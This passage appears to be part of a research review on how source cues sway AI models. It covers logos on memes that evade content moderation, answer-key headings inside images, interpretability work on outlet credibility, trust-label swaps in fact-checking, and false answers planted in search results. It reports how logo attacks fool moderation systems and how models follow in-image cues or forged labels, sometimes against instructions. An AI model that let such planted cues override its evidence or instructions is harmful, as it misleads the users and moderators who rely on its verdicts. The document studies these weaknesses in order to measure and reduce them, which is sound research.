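Some earlier experiments tested the effect of logos on tasks with a right answer. *SLANT* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2024) tested three content-moderation systems that judge whether a meme is hateful or harmless. All three used CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. Adding certain logos to hateful memes led the systems to classify many of the memes as harmless, and the accuracy of two systems fell close to chance.

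These logos had no obvious connection with harmlessness and did not represent a publisher with a record, so they were shortcuts, irrelevant to the answer. Qraitem and colleagues searched a large collection for the logos that worked best, and logos picked at random had little effect. Their experiment therefore shows what a determined attacker might achieve. Ordinary logos in ordinary posts would probably do much less harm.

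They also tried two remedies that need no retraining. One detects and covers the logos, and the other averages the model's answers over several crops of the image. Both recovered some of the lost accuracy. Covering worked better for memes, because cropping often removed words the model needed. On a news screenshot with the logo covered, the web address would still influence the answer, and so would the page layout in some models.

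The models in both studies are small or old by current standards, and nobody appears to have published the masthead test on the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest recent experiment, *GradeTrap* (Dessai, 2026), tested Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 on images of school worksheets with 60 questions about practical trade-offs. Each question had two defensible answers, so the experiment measured whether the models changed their answers, not whether they made mistakes.

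Dessai first asked each model every question five times without cues and kept only the questions that the model answered the same way at least four times. The model then saw an image with that answer written in as the student's and the opposite answer on a card beside it. Only the card's heading varied. Every prompt told the model to solve the problem independently and ignore any student answers, reviews or answer keys in the image.

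On the 45 questions that qualified for all three models, the models gave the opposite answer 5.4% of the time when the heading was "alternative answer", 7.2% for a peer review, 12.3% for a teacher's review and 24.9% for an official answer key. The increase for the peer review could be due to chance. On each model's own set of questions, the official key raised that rate by 23 percentage points for Gemini and Claude but only 6 for GPT.

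A heading in an image can therefore sway fairly recent models even when they are told to disregard it. Every prompt included that instruction, so the experiment could not measure how much it helped, and the effect might have been larger without it. An official answer key also differs from a masthead because it is presented as the answer to the question asked, whereas a masthead only identifies the page's supposed publisher.

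## Where a vision-language model forms its view of an outlet

Changing the masthead can switch Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer from an almost certain Yes to an almost certain No when the model is asked whether the source, rather than the story, is credible. Liao and Cao also tried to find where inside the model that difference arises. Their work is in mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers read and alter a model's internal numbers to learn how it produces an answer.

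### Layers and the residual stream

Qwen2.5-VL-7B represents each token of the question, and each small area of the image, as a vector of 3,584 numbers. The vectors keep their order, so each one has a position. They pass through 28 layers, and each layer makes two additions to every vector. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions. The second comes from a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time:

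vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention's addition + MLP's addition

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the channel through which the parts of a model exchange information.

The model computes Yes or No from the final vector at the last position. This is the only position that can draw on the whole page and the whole question, because a position can take in information from earlier positions but never from later ones (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Information about the masthead starts at the image's positions, so attention has to carry it to the last position before it can affect the answer.

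### Reading the outlet with a linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's vectors. It multiplies each of a vector's 3,584 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If a probe for layer 10 can identify which pages carry a reputable name, that layer's vectors contain that information in a simple form.

Liao and Cao first trained a probe at each layer to separate the four high-rated outlets from the four low-rated ones. The probes were right every time at every layer, but this result is uninformative because it holds even at the first layer, which has barely begun to process the page. With only eight outlets, a probe can identify each name by its characters and memorise its group. RoBERTa evidently did something similar when Zhou and colleagues shuffled the outlets' labels.

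*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this problem. Researchers also train the probe on random labels, which it can only memorise, and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. Liao and Cao gave each outlet a random but fixed label, and the probes still averaged 64% accuracy. They concluded that they could not tell from the perfect scores where the model forms its view.

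Memorised names cannot fully explain this result, since the simple probe also did almost perfectly on outlets left out of its training. The probe may have relied on page style, which also differed between the two groups.

A harder test was to predict each page's log-odds, again for an outlet that the probe had not seen in training. Liao and Cao measured success by R², the share of the variation in these scores that the probe predicts. R² peaked at 0.79 in layer 19. Going by the eight outlets' average scores, a probe that recognised only the page style would get about 0.5, so the actual probe had picked up something more. But eight outlets are very few for estimating R².

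No probe can show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Barez and colleagues point out that vectors can hold leftovers from earlier processing that later layers ignore. To find out whether the model uses a vector, researchers have to change the vector and see what happens to the answer.

### Copying a vector from one page to another

Activation patching does this by copying a vector from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". A researcher then runs the model on a similar sentence about the Eiffel Tower, saves the vector at one layer and position, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the Colosseum sentence. If the answer changes to "Paris", the copied vector was enough to change it.

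Liao and Cao took the Daily Mail's page as the donor and the National Enquirer's as the recipient, with the same article and page style. They copied the vector at the last position, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the difference between the two pages it carried over:

transfer = (score after copying − recipient's score) ÷ (donor's score − recipient's score)

The National Enquirer's name had averaged −4.59 log-odds and the Daily Mail's +1.48, a difference of 6.07. At layer 21 the transfer was 0.85, so copying that vector would raise the National Enquirer's score by 0.85 × 6.07 = 5.16, to about +0.57. The table repeats this calculation for other layers.

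| Layer copied | Transfer | National Enquirer's score | Probability of Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.03 | −4.41 | 1% |
| 18 | 0.05 | −4.29 | 1% |
| 19 | 0.37 | −2.34 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.54 | −1.31 | 21% |
| 21 | 0.85 | +0.57 | 64% |
| 24 | 0.90 | +0.87 | 71% |
| 28 | 1.00 | +1.48 | 81% |

Copying had almost no effect before layer 19, but by layer 21 it reversed the answer, even though the page still carried the National Enquirer's name. Page style cannot explain the reversal, because it was the same on both pages. The sudden change between these layers is more informative than the full transfer at layer 28, which is expected because the answer depends only on the copied vector by then.

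Liao and Cao's experiment shows that the model's view of the outlet reaches the last position at layers 19 to 21. They say the view forms at those layers, but it may form earlier. For example, the model could recognise the National Enquirer at layer 8 and keep the result at the masthead's position until attention moved it to the last position at layer 19. Copying only the last position would give the same table whether the view formed early or at layers 19 to 21.

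Something similar happens in a text model. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave Qwen 32B conflicting estimates from four people in a workplace chat and asked it for a single figure. They disrupted the text that described one person's methods, then restored the model's vectors layer by layer. The vectors at the disrupted text mattered most in the lower layers, and the vector at the last position mattered most in the upper layers. Repeating the masthead experiment at the image's positions would show whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B works the same way.

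The starting layer also depends on which pages the researcher compares. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that activation patching traces only the difference between the two inputs compared and does not support claims about other inputs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), whose procedure Liao and Cao follow, found that the choice of metric and method can also change the result. When Liao and Cao later tested pages that differed more in credibility, layer 18 already transferred 46% of the difference. A range of 18 to 21 fits their data better than a sharp start at 19.

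Liao and Cao repeated the experiment on InternVL3-8B and report the effect at the same relative depth, about 68% of the way through the model. Transfer was zero at 57% of the depth, 0.48 at 64% and 0.53 at 68%, so the effect began slightly earlier than in Qwen's first test. They overstate the separation between the two models by calling them independently trained. According to *LingoLoop Attack* (2025), InternVL3-8B contains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also comes from the Qwen2.5 family. This shared ancestry could explain why the effect appears at a similar depth in both.

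### Why the name outweighs the evidence

Liao and Cao tested whether the name outweighs the sourcing because it takes its own route through the model and bypasses the evidence. They patched between pages with the same text but different names, then between pages with the same name but better or worse sourcing.

Averaged over layers 19 to 21, copying transferred 0.76 of the name's effect and 0.75 of the sourcing's effect, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.03 to +0.05. Changing the name moved the final score by 10.4 points and changing the sourcing moved it by 3.6, so copying carried over about 7.9 points (0.76 × 10.4) for the name and 2.7 points (0.75 × 3.6) for the sourcing. Liao and Cao conclude that the two pass through a shared pathway with equal efficiency, and that the name outweighs the sourcing because it makes the larger difference.

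I find the second half of this explanation rather thin. The figures 10.4 and 3.6 are differences in the model's final scores, so saying that the name has more effect because its difference is larger nearly repeats the result. It doesn't explain why the model gives so much more weight to a name than to good sourcing.

The matching numbers also don't establish that the two signals share a pathway. Everything that affects the answer eventually passes through the last position, so two signals could travel by separate routes, arrive there at the same layers and produce the same transfer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, in which a copied vector affects only one chosen later component, to tell separate routes apart. The equal transfers do make it less likely that the name signal reaches the answer much earlier than the evidence does.

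Patching one component at a time also generally cannot show whether that component's effect stays the same after another component changes, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows. This need not be a serious problem in practice. In one well-studied circuit in GPT-2, an early language model, the paper reports that the effect changed by a median of only 2.6%. The final scores for the screenshots are also somewhat reassuring. Better sourcing raised the score by about the same amount under high-rated and low-rated names, so the effects of sourcing and name add up, at least in the output.

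Better sourcing mattered as much under the New York Times's name as under the Sun's. If a trusted name replaced checking, as is often assumed, sourcing should have mattered less under the Times's name. The model could also identify whether an article cited named sources, but it gave that evidence less weight than the outlet's name.

### Evidence that a model can see and evidence it must check

Pradhan and Goley found a case in which models do seem to stop checking claims. In their workplace chats, one person sometimes reported impossible statistics, such as a confidence interval far too narrow for the sample size. They trained probes on Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B to separate valid statistics from impossible ones, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training, such as marketing instead of venture capital. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.87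 and 0.88 when the model was given the claim alone. They fell to 0.52 and 0.56 when the model had to weigh the claim against three other people's.

Another probe could still detect, at 0.83 and 0.92, whether the description of the methods suited the task. The models' vectors therefore represented whether the analysis sounded right, but the signal that the numbers were wrong had either gone or taken a form that the probes could not detect. The models' estimates followed the same pattern. Across the six models that Pradhan and Goley tested, a lone dissenter gained about 74% as much extra influence from impossible statistics as from valid ones.

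One study asked for a rating of a source and the other for an estimate of a number, but the difference in the kind of evidence probably matters more. Liao and Cao's well-sourced articles differ visibly from the poorly sourced ones in their wording, such as named officials in place of "sources say". Spotting an impossible confidence interval takes some arithmetic. A model could therefore notice good sourcing whatever the outlet and still miss an error that it would catch if it examined the claim alone. Liao and Cao's result shows that a famous name doesn't stop a model from noticing good sourcing, but it doesn't show that the model checks whether the sourced statements are true.

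### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

Patching copies a whole vector, which contains much besides the model's view of the outlet. Researchers can try to divide the vector into meaningful parts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each vector from only a few of them. They then look at which inputs activate a feature and guess what it stands for.

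Liao and Cao trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors at the last position of layer 20, with 28,672 features and at most 32 active at a time. It reproduced 97.5% of the variation in the vectors. One feature was active for the New York Times, Reuters and the BBC, and its strength correlated at +0.75 with the credibility score. Another was active for the National Enquirer, the Sun and the Daily Mirror, with a correlation of −0.84.

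Autoencoders are unstable, though. Barez and colleagues report that retraining one from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features. Liao and Cao therefore trained theirs five times. Each run produced a feature that correlated strongly with credibility (mean absolute correlation 0.81), with high-rated outlets at one extreme and low-rated outlets at the other.

This is a lenient test of stability. In each run, Liao and Cao picked the best match among thousands of features, on pages from a handful of outlets, so a few features would probably match quite well by luck. They make a similar point about another result, where all the features combined predicted the score perfectly, which they say is to be expected with so many features. The outlets at the two extremes also had different page styles, so a feature could partly reflect layout. When they tried to trace the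 name's advantage over the evidence to particular features, the result was inconclusive because credibility was spread over many of them.

### Steering the model's rating

Steering tests a feature by adding its direction to the model's vectors during a run:

steered vector = original vector + α × feature's direction

The number α sets how strongly a feature is applied. With the low-credibility feature at α = 64, the New York Times's score fell from +6.25 to +2.62. With the high-credibility feature at the same strength, the National Enquirer's rose from −4.81 to −3.19. Neither answer changed, since the probability of Yes was still 93% for the Times and 4% for the Enquirer. Liao and Cao infer from the uneven effects that the model represents low credibility more robustly, but they used two different features, and one may control the score better than the other.

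They then steered the model with the low-credibility feature on the pages that paired names with good or poor sourcing. For poorly sourced articles, steering lowered the average score under high-rated names from +1.58 (an 83% probability of Yes) to −0.76 (32%). The gap between high-rated and low-rated names narrowed by 41%, from 5.79 to 3.44. Stronger steering, at α = 96, nearly eliminated it.

Liao and Cao steered only the pages with high-rated names, so the scores under low-rated names could not have changed. They nevertheless describe the intervention as selective because those scores stayed the same. Anyone using this method in a screening system would have to know in advance which outlets to mark down.

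Steering also left the model with only 75% of its sensitivity to sourcing. If that figure refers to the steered pages, their well-sourced articles lost about 3.2 points and their poorly sourced ones lost 2.3, a difference that would be undesirable in a screening system. The instruction to ignore the outlet reduced the gap by 89% without this drawback, so steering is more useful as an experiment than as a remedy.

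This experiment shows that the direction can control the score, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the direction to rate outlets. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how changing a vector along one direction can produce the expected answer through a part of the model that is usually inactive. A direction that made the model more likely to answer No to any question would also lower the New York Times's score. Steering the model while it answers an unrelated yes-or-no question would help rule out such a general bias toward No.

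Steering along the direction also affected outlets that had not been used to choose it, though less strongly. Liao and Cao made pages for seven more outlets: NPR, the Associated Press, Al Jazeera, PBS NewsHour, Breitbart, InfoWars and the Daily Star. They steered only the first four. Scores for those four fell by 0.039 points for each unit of α, about 61% of the 0.063-point fall for the original high-rated outlets, so the feature is not just a record of the original names.

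### Training, scale and replication

These experiments all start from a finished model, so they cannot show when the model began to associate the New York Times with credibility. It may have learned this from articles about newspapers, from links and citations, or from people who later rated its answers. Barez and colleagues describe two ways to investigate such questions: comparing saved versions of a model from different stages of training, and estimating which training texts most influenced an answer. Nobody appears to have used either method to study outlet names in a vision-language model. Pradhan and Goley found that later training made their models more sensitive to the description of methods but did not teach them to check the numbers, which suggests that such training can strengthen a preference for credible-looking sources.

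It is also unclear whether larger models work the same way. Liao and Cao looked inside only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and they ran the 7-billion-parameter model in a compressed form. When they tested models of other sizes, they recorded only the answers, which do not show which layers produced them. Outside researchers cannot patch or steer the leading closed models, because both methods require access to a model's internal vectors.

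No other team seems to have repeated the work. Liao and Cao are releasing their code and invented pages, but not the real logos and screenshots, so others can rerun the tests that use outlets' names. The most useful change to the experiment would be to put every outlet on both the broadsheet and the tabloid page, which would show how much of the probe and autoencoder results came from the layout.

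## Changing the trust rating while the evidence stays the same

Some fact-checking systems look up a trust rating for every source and show it to the model beside the evidence, so the model doesn't rely only on its associations with an outlet's name. Su and colleagues built a label-swap test, TrustSwap, to measure how HIGH and LOW trust labels affect a model's judgement of a claim, not of its source.

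The model gives a verdict (SUPPORTS, REFUTES or NEI, short for "not enough information"), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a yes or no on whether it needs more evidence. TrustSwap records the yes or no but never runs another search.

### Which answers a label may change

TrustSwap tests the rule that the text of the evidence should decide the verdict, while the labels may change only the model's confidence and whether it opts to search further. Su and colleagues give two reasons for this rule. First, the labels come from the system and not from the evidence, so they can be wrong, out of date or forged. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists forged high-reliability labels on misleading content as a threat it has not yet tested. Second, the model can still express doubt about a source by lowering its confidence or opting to search further, so it loses nothing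 by basing the verdict on the text.

If the only evidence that a minister has resigned is a post on a site known for inventing stories, "not enough information" (NEI) seems a good verdict, and arguably a better one than SUPPORTS with a confidence of 0.3. Su and colleagues accept that a system could reasonably abstain in such cases, so they count two kinds of change separately. In a reversal, the verdict moves between SUPPORTS and REFUTES. In an abstention flip, it moves to or from NEI. Someone who thinks a low rating justifies abstaining can look only at the reversals.

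When the evidence conflicts, a rating may be the only reason to prefer one report to another. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol always sided with the source that had the better record. Swapping the two sources' records in that test changed how often other models chose one of the accounts, by 88 percentage points for Kimi-K2.6, 73 for Grok 4.3, 33 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.4. A large shift is not a mistake here, because nothing in these disputes settled which account was true.

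Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, argue that models should use a source's background to reach a verdict. Their results only modestly support this. Adding background from Media Bias/Fact Check to the prompt raised the accuracy of direct answers by 0.7 to 2.8 points across three models and two versions of their dataset. About four in five of the claims were false, and few of the methods they tried were more accurate than always answering No.

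### The swap and the flip rate

TrustSwap contains 1,584 claims from three datasets. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collected real-world claims that 50 organisations had fact-checked, along with evidence from the web. Ge and colleagues built CONFACT from claims for which a Google search returned pages on both sides. SciFact contains claims about findings in scientific papers. The table shows how many claims had each combination of labels.

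| Dataset | Claims | HIGH but no LOW | LOW but no HIGH | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 984 | 700 | 158 | 85 | 41 |
| CONFACT | 400 | 197 | 36 | 167 | 0 |
| SciFact | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The swap changes HIGH labels to LOW and LOW labels to HIGH, and leaves any MEDIUM or UNKNOWN labels unchanged. Su and colleagues' hand-made list overrides Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. It rates scientific journals, governments and news agencies HIGH, mainstream news MEDIUM, and tabloids and social media LOW. The swap therefore changes a news agency on that list from HIGH to LOW but leaves a mainstream newspaper at MEDIUM.

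For claims with HIGH sources and no LOW ones, the swap lowers trust, so a model that follows the rule should become less confident and request more evidence. For claims with LOW sources and no HIGH ones, it should do the opposite. The verdict should stay the same in every case.

The flip rate is the percentage of confident pairs in which the verdict changes. A pair is the model's answers to a claim before and after the swap. It counts as confident if at least one answer has a confidence of 0.7 or more. In an invented example, a model judges 12 claims, and two pairs are excluded because both confidences are below 0.7. Of the remaining ten, seven keep their verdict, two change from SUPPORTS to NEI (not enough information), and one changes from SUPPORTS to REFUTES. The flip rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%, with 20% from abstentions and 10% from reversals. A critic who considers abstention acceptable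 would count only the reversals, giving a rate of 10%.

### A count of deportations and a funeral

Su and colleagues illustrate the two kinds of flip with claims from AVeriTeC. Both examples come from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they trained on fact-checking, and both flips occurred in all five training runs.

In one example, the claim is that ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, removed thousands of gang members. The evidence is two figures from ice.gov, 5,396 and 5,872. When both were labelled HIGH, the model answered SUPPORTS with a confidence of 0.95 and requested nothing more. When both were labelled LOW, it answered NEI (not enough information) with a confidence of 0.3 to 0.5 and requested another search. The correct answer in the dataset is SUPPORTS.

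The drop in confidence and the request for more evidence follow the rule, but the new verdict, an abstention, breaks it. The abstention is still easy to defend. ICE reports that it removed 5,872 "known or suspected" gang members in the 2018 fiscal year, 9% more than in 2017, which suggests that 5,396 is the 2017 figure. Both numbers are the agency's count of its own work, so someone told not to trust the agency has little evidence left.

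The other claim is that people did not practise social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. According to one piece of evidence, the church would admit only 240 people because of distancing precautions. According to another, from Facebook, the senior pastor referred to social distancing. The third contains little besides a "Yes" and a photo credit. Only the Facebook item had a HIGH or LOW label, and the swap raised it from LOW to HIGH. The model's verdict changed from SUPPORTS to REFUTES, with a confidence of 0.95 and no search request both times.

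Doubt about Facebook can't justify the original answer, since the church's limit on numbers also counts against the claim. This is the more troubling failure because a user would see a firm verdict each time, with no sign that it depended on a label. The swap happened to correct the model, since the right answer is REFUTES, but the flip rate measures only whether a label changes the verdict, not whether either verdict is right.

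### Confidence and search follow the rule better than the verdict does

Su and colleagues tested five models: Qwen3 with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (4B and 8B), each before and after Su and colleagues trained it, and Veri-R1. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, had trained that model to search a trusted collection of documents and judge claims from what it found. Su and colleagues used two prompts with each of three datasets, giving six settings. The first prompt only explains the labels, and the second also states the rule. The table shows their main setting, AVeriTeC with the first prompt. The last two columns show changes in percentage points for claims where the swap lowered trust.

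| Model | Flip rate (%) | Reversals (%) | Confidence | Requests to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6 | 1.2 | −6.6 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 8.9 | 1.9 | −7.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 4.2 | −11.0 | +11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 15.0 | 2.6 | −12.4 | +17.3 |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3 | 2.6 | −14.3 | +17.6 |

Confidence moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons across all models, settings and directions of change, and so did requests to search. The exception was Veri-R1 on a group of ten claims. However, this is a weak test because it counts even very small changes. When the swap raised trust on CONFACT, the trained 4B model gained only 0.8 points of confidence under the plainer prompt, and nobody has established how large the change should be.

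Across the six settings, swapping the trust ratings changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts in the Qwen3 models and 16% to 50% in Veri-R1. The 50% figure came from CONFACT with the prompt that states the rule. Su and colleagues ran Veri-R1 with their own prompt and outside the search system it was built for, so its figures are a poor guide to how it would perform in use.

Most of the changed verdicts involved abstention. In the trained 4B model's main setting, 78% of changes involved the verdict "not enough information" (NEI), usually because the model abstained after the source's rating changed from HIGH to LOW. Reversals from one definite verdict to the opposite made up 13% to 40% of changes, depending on the model.

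Su and colleagues argue that weighing sources by reliability cannot explain most of the reversals. In the trained 4B model, 74% of them occurred on claims with HIGH sources and no LOW ones, where the swap lowers all the HIGH sources together. The argument holds when every source is rated HIGH, but these claims can also have MEDIUM sources, which the swap leaves unchanged. A government page rated HIGH would then drop below a newspaper rated MEDIUM, giving a model that sides with the better-rated source a reason to change its verdict. Counting only reversals on claims whose sources all started at HIGH would show whether the argument is right.

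Someone could easily have concluded from the confidence scores alone that these models handle labels well. Other kinds of source label can produce the reverse pattern. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own instead of another source's, but they corrected every wrong answer in the matched comparisons, whichever label it had.

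### How training made the larger model worse

Su and colleagues trained the Qwen3 models with a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes eight answers to the same claim, and a formula gives each one a reward. The training program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

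Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. In a simplified example, two of the eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6.

The reward used in training had terms for the right format, the right verdict and citing the right evidence, but none for trust. Even so, training raised the 8B model's flip rate in all six settings, by 1.9 to 6.8 percentage points. In the main setting, it rose from 10.5% to 15.0%, while accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. For the 4B model, the changes were small, with increases in some settings and decreases in others.

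A model can learn to use a label that isn't part of the reward if the label goes with the rewarded answer. In the 311 training claims, LOW always appeared with REFUTES, so a model that answered REFUTES whenever it saw LOW was always rewarded for a correct verdict. Training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded answer, and *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that the updates cannot separate what made the task learnable from what merely accompanied it. Song and colleagues' shopping agents came to prefer a shop in much the same way.

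The training data offered another shortcut besides the labels. All 211 training claims from CONFACT were REFUTES, and Su and colleagues' percentages for each verdict imply that none of the 100 from SciFact were. A model could have identified every REFUTES claim by noticing that it wasn't about a scientific paper, much as the classifiers trained on Reuters articles could succeed by recognising the publisher.

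The correlation between LOW and REFUTES doesn't explain the 8B results very well. If the model had learned that LOW means REFUTES, lowering the labels should have caused more reversals, but reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6% of confident pairs, and abstention flips rose from 6.3% to 12.5%. No training claim with a LOW source had NEI as its correct verdict, so the model did not learn to link LOW with NEI directly from the data. The 4B model trained on the same claims and showed no consistent increase.

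A more likely explanation is that training made the 8B model abstain more often in general. Its share of NEI answers on the original evidence rose from 16% to 26%, so more claims may have been close enough to NEI for a lower label to change the answer. Su and colleagues did not test either explanation. They suggest training on data in which labels and verdicts are unrelated, which would show how much the correlation matters. By the more lenient standard, which counts only reversals as errors, training improved the 8B model.

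Rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably make models more careful with bad evidence either. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted false answers in search results and used GRPO to reward models for answering correctly despite them. The share of planted answers that models repeated fell from 83.1% to 80.6% in Qwen3-30B, but rose from 68.8% to 71.3% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 67.2% to 68.1% in Gemma-4-31B.

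### Training on both versions of a claim

Su and colleagues' remedy is trust-swap augmentation, which changes the training data and leaves the reward alone. It works as follows:

1. Take a training claim that has at least one HIGH or LOW source.
2. Make a copy with the labels swapped and the same correct verdict.
3. Have the model write eight answers to the original and eight to the copy.
4. Compute the advantages separately within each group of eight, and update the model on both.

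After this change, a claim that had only HIGH sources and the verdict SUPPORTS also appears with only LOW sources and the same verdict. A model that answers REFUTES whenever LOW appears now loses reward. The procedure doesn't reward or penalise any particular confidence or search decision, so the labels can still affect both.

Even after the augmentation, every training claim with both HIGH and LOW sources has the verdict REFUTES. A model could learn to associate mixed labels with REFUTES, and the swap test would not reveal this because a claim with both labels still has both after the swap.

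The table compares 4B models trained with and without the augmentation. Asterisks mark changes whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Dataset | Prompt | Flip rate without augmentation (%) | Change with augmentation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | Explains labels | 8.92 | −1.12* |
| AVeriTeC | Also states the rule | 19.99 | −1.49* |
| SciFact | Explains labels | 3.80 | −0.56 |
| SciFact | Also states the rule | 10.05 | +0.44 |
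| CONFACT | Explains labels | 4.40 | −1.52* |
| CONFACT | Also states the rule | 8.24 | −1.66* |

The four marked reductions in flip rate were 7% to 35% in relative terms. Accuracy was slightly higher in all six settings, and the labels affected confidence and search requests about as strongly as before. Training also lowered the flip rate by 1.35 points when Su and colleagues replaced every label with UNKNOWN, a change not used in training, so its effect was not limited to one particular swap.

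The absolute gain is small. In the main setting, the average number of flips per run fell from 71.8 to 65.7, so about six more of the 984 claims kept their verdict. All of the improvement came from abstention flips. Reversals stayed at 1.9%, so there was no improvement if only reversals count as errors. Of the 29 claims that had flipped in at least four of the five ordinary runs, 23 still flipped in all three augmented runs.

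The asterisks also overstate the evidence. With three augmented runs, an interval can exclude zero more or less whenever all three runs improve, which would happen one time in eight if the method had no effect. Su and colleagues saw a few runs mislead when they tested extra rewards for trust-appropriate behaviour. The rewards seemed to reduce the influence of labels on verdicts in single pilot runs, but the benefit disappeared over five runs. The reduction under UNKNOWN labels makes it less likely that the augmentation result was luck, though that reduction comes from the same three trained models.

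At 8B, Su and colleagues detected no benefit from augmentation in any of the six settings. The main flip rate was 15.0% without augmentation and 14.7% with it, and the interval for the difference runs from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 1.3. That range includes both a reduction as large as the one at 4B and no reduction. The larger model became unstable at the original learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, so they cut the rate to a quarter and kept the same 25 steps. They suggest that this may have weakened the effect of the swapped copies, but they haven't tested longer training.

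### The rating changes but the name does not

TrustSwap keeps every domain in place, so it measures the effect of the rating, not the brand. A model that trusted ice.gov because of its name and ignored the labels would have a flip rate of zero. The swap creates odd combinations, such as a government site with a LOW label or Facebook with a HIGH one, and a familiar domain may weaken the effect of a label that contradicts it. Su and colleagues did not run the opposite test, in which the labels and texts stay the same and the domains change places.

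Yang and colleagues compared names and ratings more directly, on factual questions with false answers planted in the search results. They added a rating or a source name and told six models to consider it when choosing what to use. The models repeated the false answer 75.4% of the time with nothing added, 74.9% with a HIGH rating and 70.3% with a LOW one. With a source name, the rates were 72.4% for Wikipedia, 72.2% for Reuters, 72.0% for Reddit and 71.1% for X. Changing the rating from HIGH to LOW lowered the rate by 4.6 points, while changing Reuters to X lowered it by 1.1. The search results also included their original web addresses, which may have made an added "Reuters" less convincing.

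Yang and colleagues welcome the lower figure under the LOW rating and recommend such labels to companies that provide search results. Su and colleagues count it as a fault when an answer changes with the label. Much of this disagreement comes from the design of the two experiments. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the planted answers were always false, so a LOW rating was a fair warning and a model that acted on it did better. TrustSwap swaps labels regardless of the sources' records, so a model gains nothing by following them.

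## When a claimed authority persuades a model and when it does not

In Yang and colleagues' search experiment, changing a source's rating from HIGH to LOW reduced how often models repeated a false answer by less than five percentage points. In other experiments, claims of authority have shifted models' answers by more than 40 points, had no effect, or shifted them in the opposite direction. Most of these experiments name experts, institutions or kinds of author instead of news outlets, but they help explain the outlet results because they vary things that the outlet experiments kept fixed.

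### A hint about reputable outlets

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through Deception*, built DeceptionDecoded, a collection of 12,000 captioned news images. They used AI models to change either the caption or the image in real news items, sometimes misleadingly and sometimes without altering the meaning. A vision-language model receives the image, the caption and a trustworthy article about the same event, then judges whether the creator intentionally distorted the piece to mislead readers.

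Wu and colleagues then added one of two hints to the prompt. In the trusting hint, they wrote that the piece is "sourced from reputable outlets and is therefore unlikely to contain intentional distortions". In the sceptical hint, they did not mention the source and warned that the piece probably contained distortions. With the trusting hint, all ten models they tested caught a smaller share of the misleading pieces, with drops of 6 to 42 percentage points. The table shows how often three of the models called a piece distorted.

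| Model and type of piece | No hint (%) | Trusting hint (%) | Sceptical hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, misleading | 71.1 | 29.3 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o, faithful | 17.7 | 2.6 | 38.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, misleading | 69.7 | 49.3 | 88.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, faithful | 13.9 | 6.1 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, misleading | 35.3 | 1.2 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, faithful | 4.1 | 0.4 | 96.6 |

GPT-4o could still tell misleading pieces from faithful ones when given a hint. Without a hint, its odds of calling a piece distorted were about 11 times as high for misleading pieces as for faithful ones. The ratio was about 16 with the trusting hint and 11 with the sceptical one. The hints mainly changed how readily GPT-4o and Claude called any piece distorted. But Qwen lost much of its ability to tell the two kinds apart under the trusting hint, and its ratio fell from about 13 to 3.

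The effects are large, but it is hard to tell how much of them comes from authority. The trusting hint names no outlet, and its second half nearly gives the model the answer. The sceptical hint also nearly gives the answer, without mentioning a source, and it too changed the answers a lot. A prompt stating only that the piece came from a reputable outlet would show how much the source contributes.

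### Planted documents in research reports

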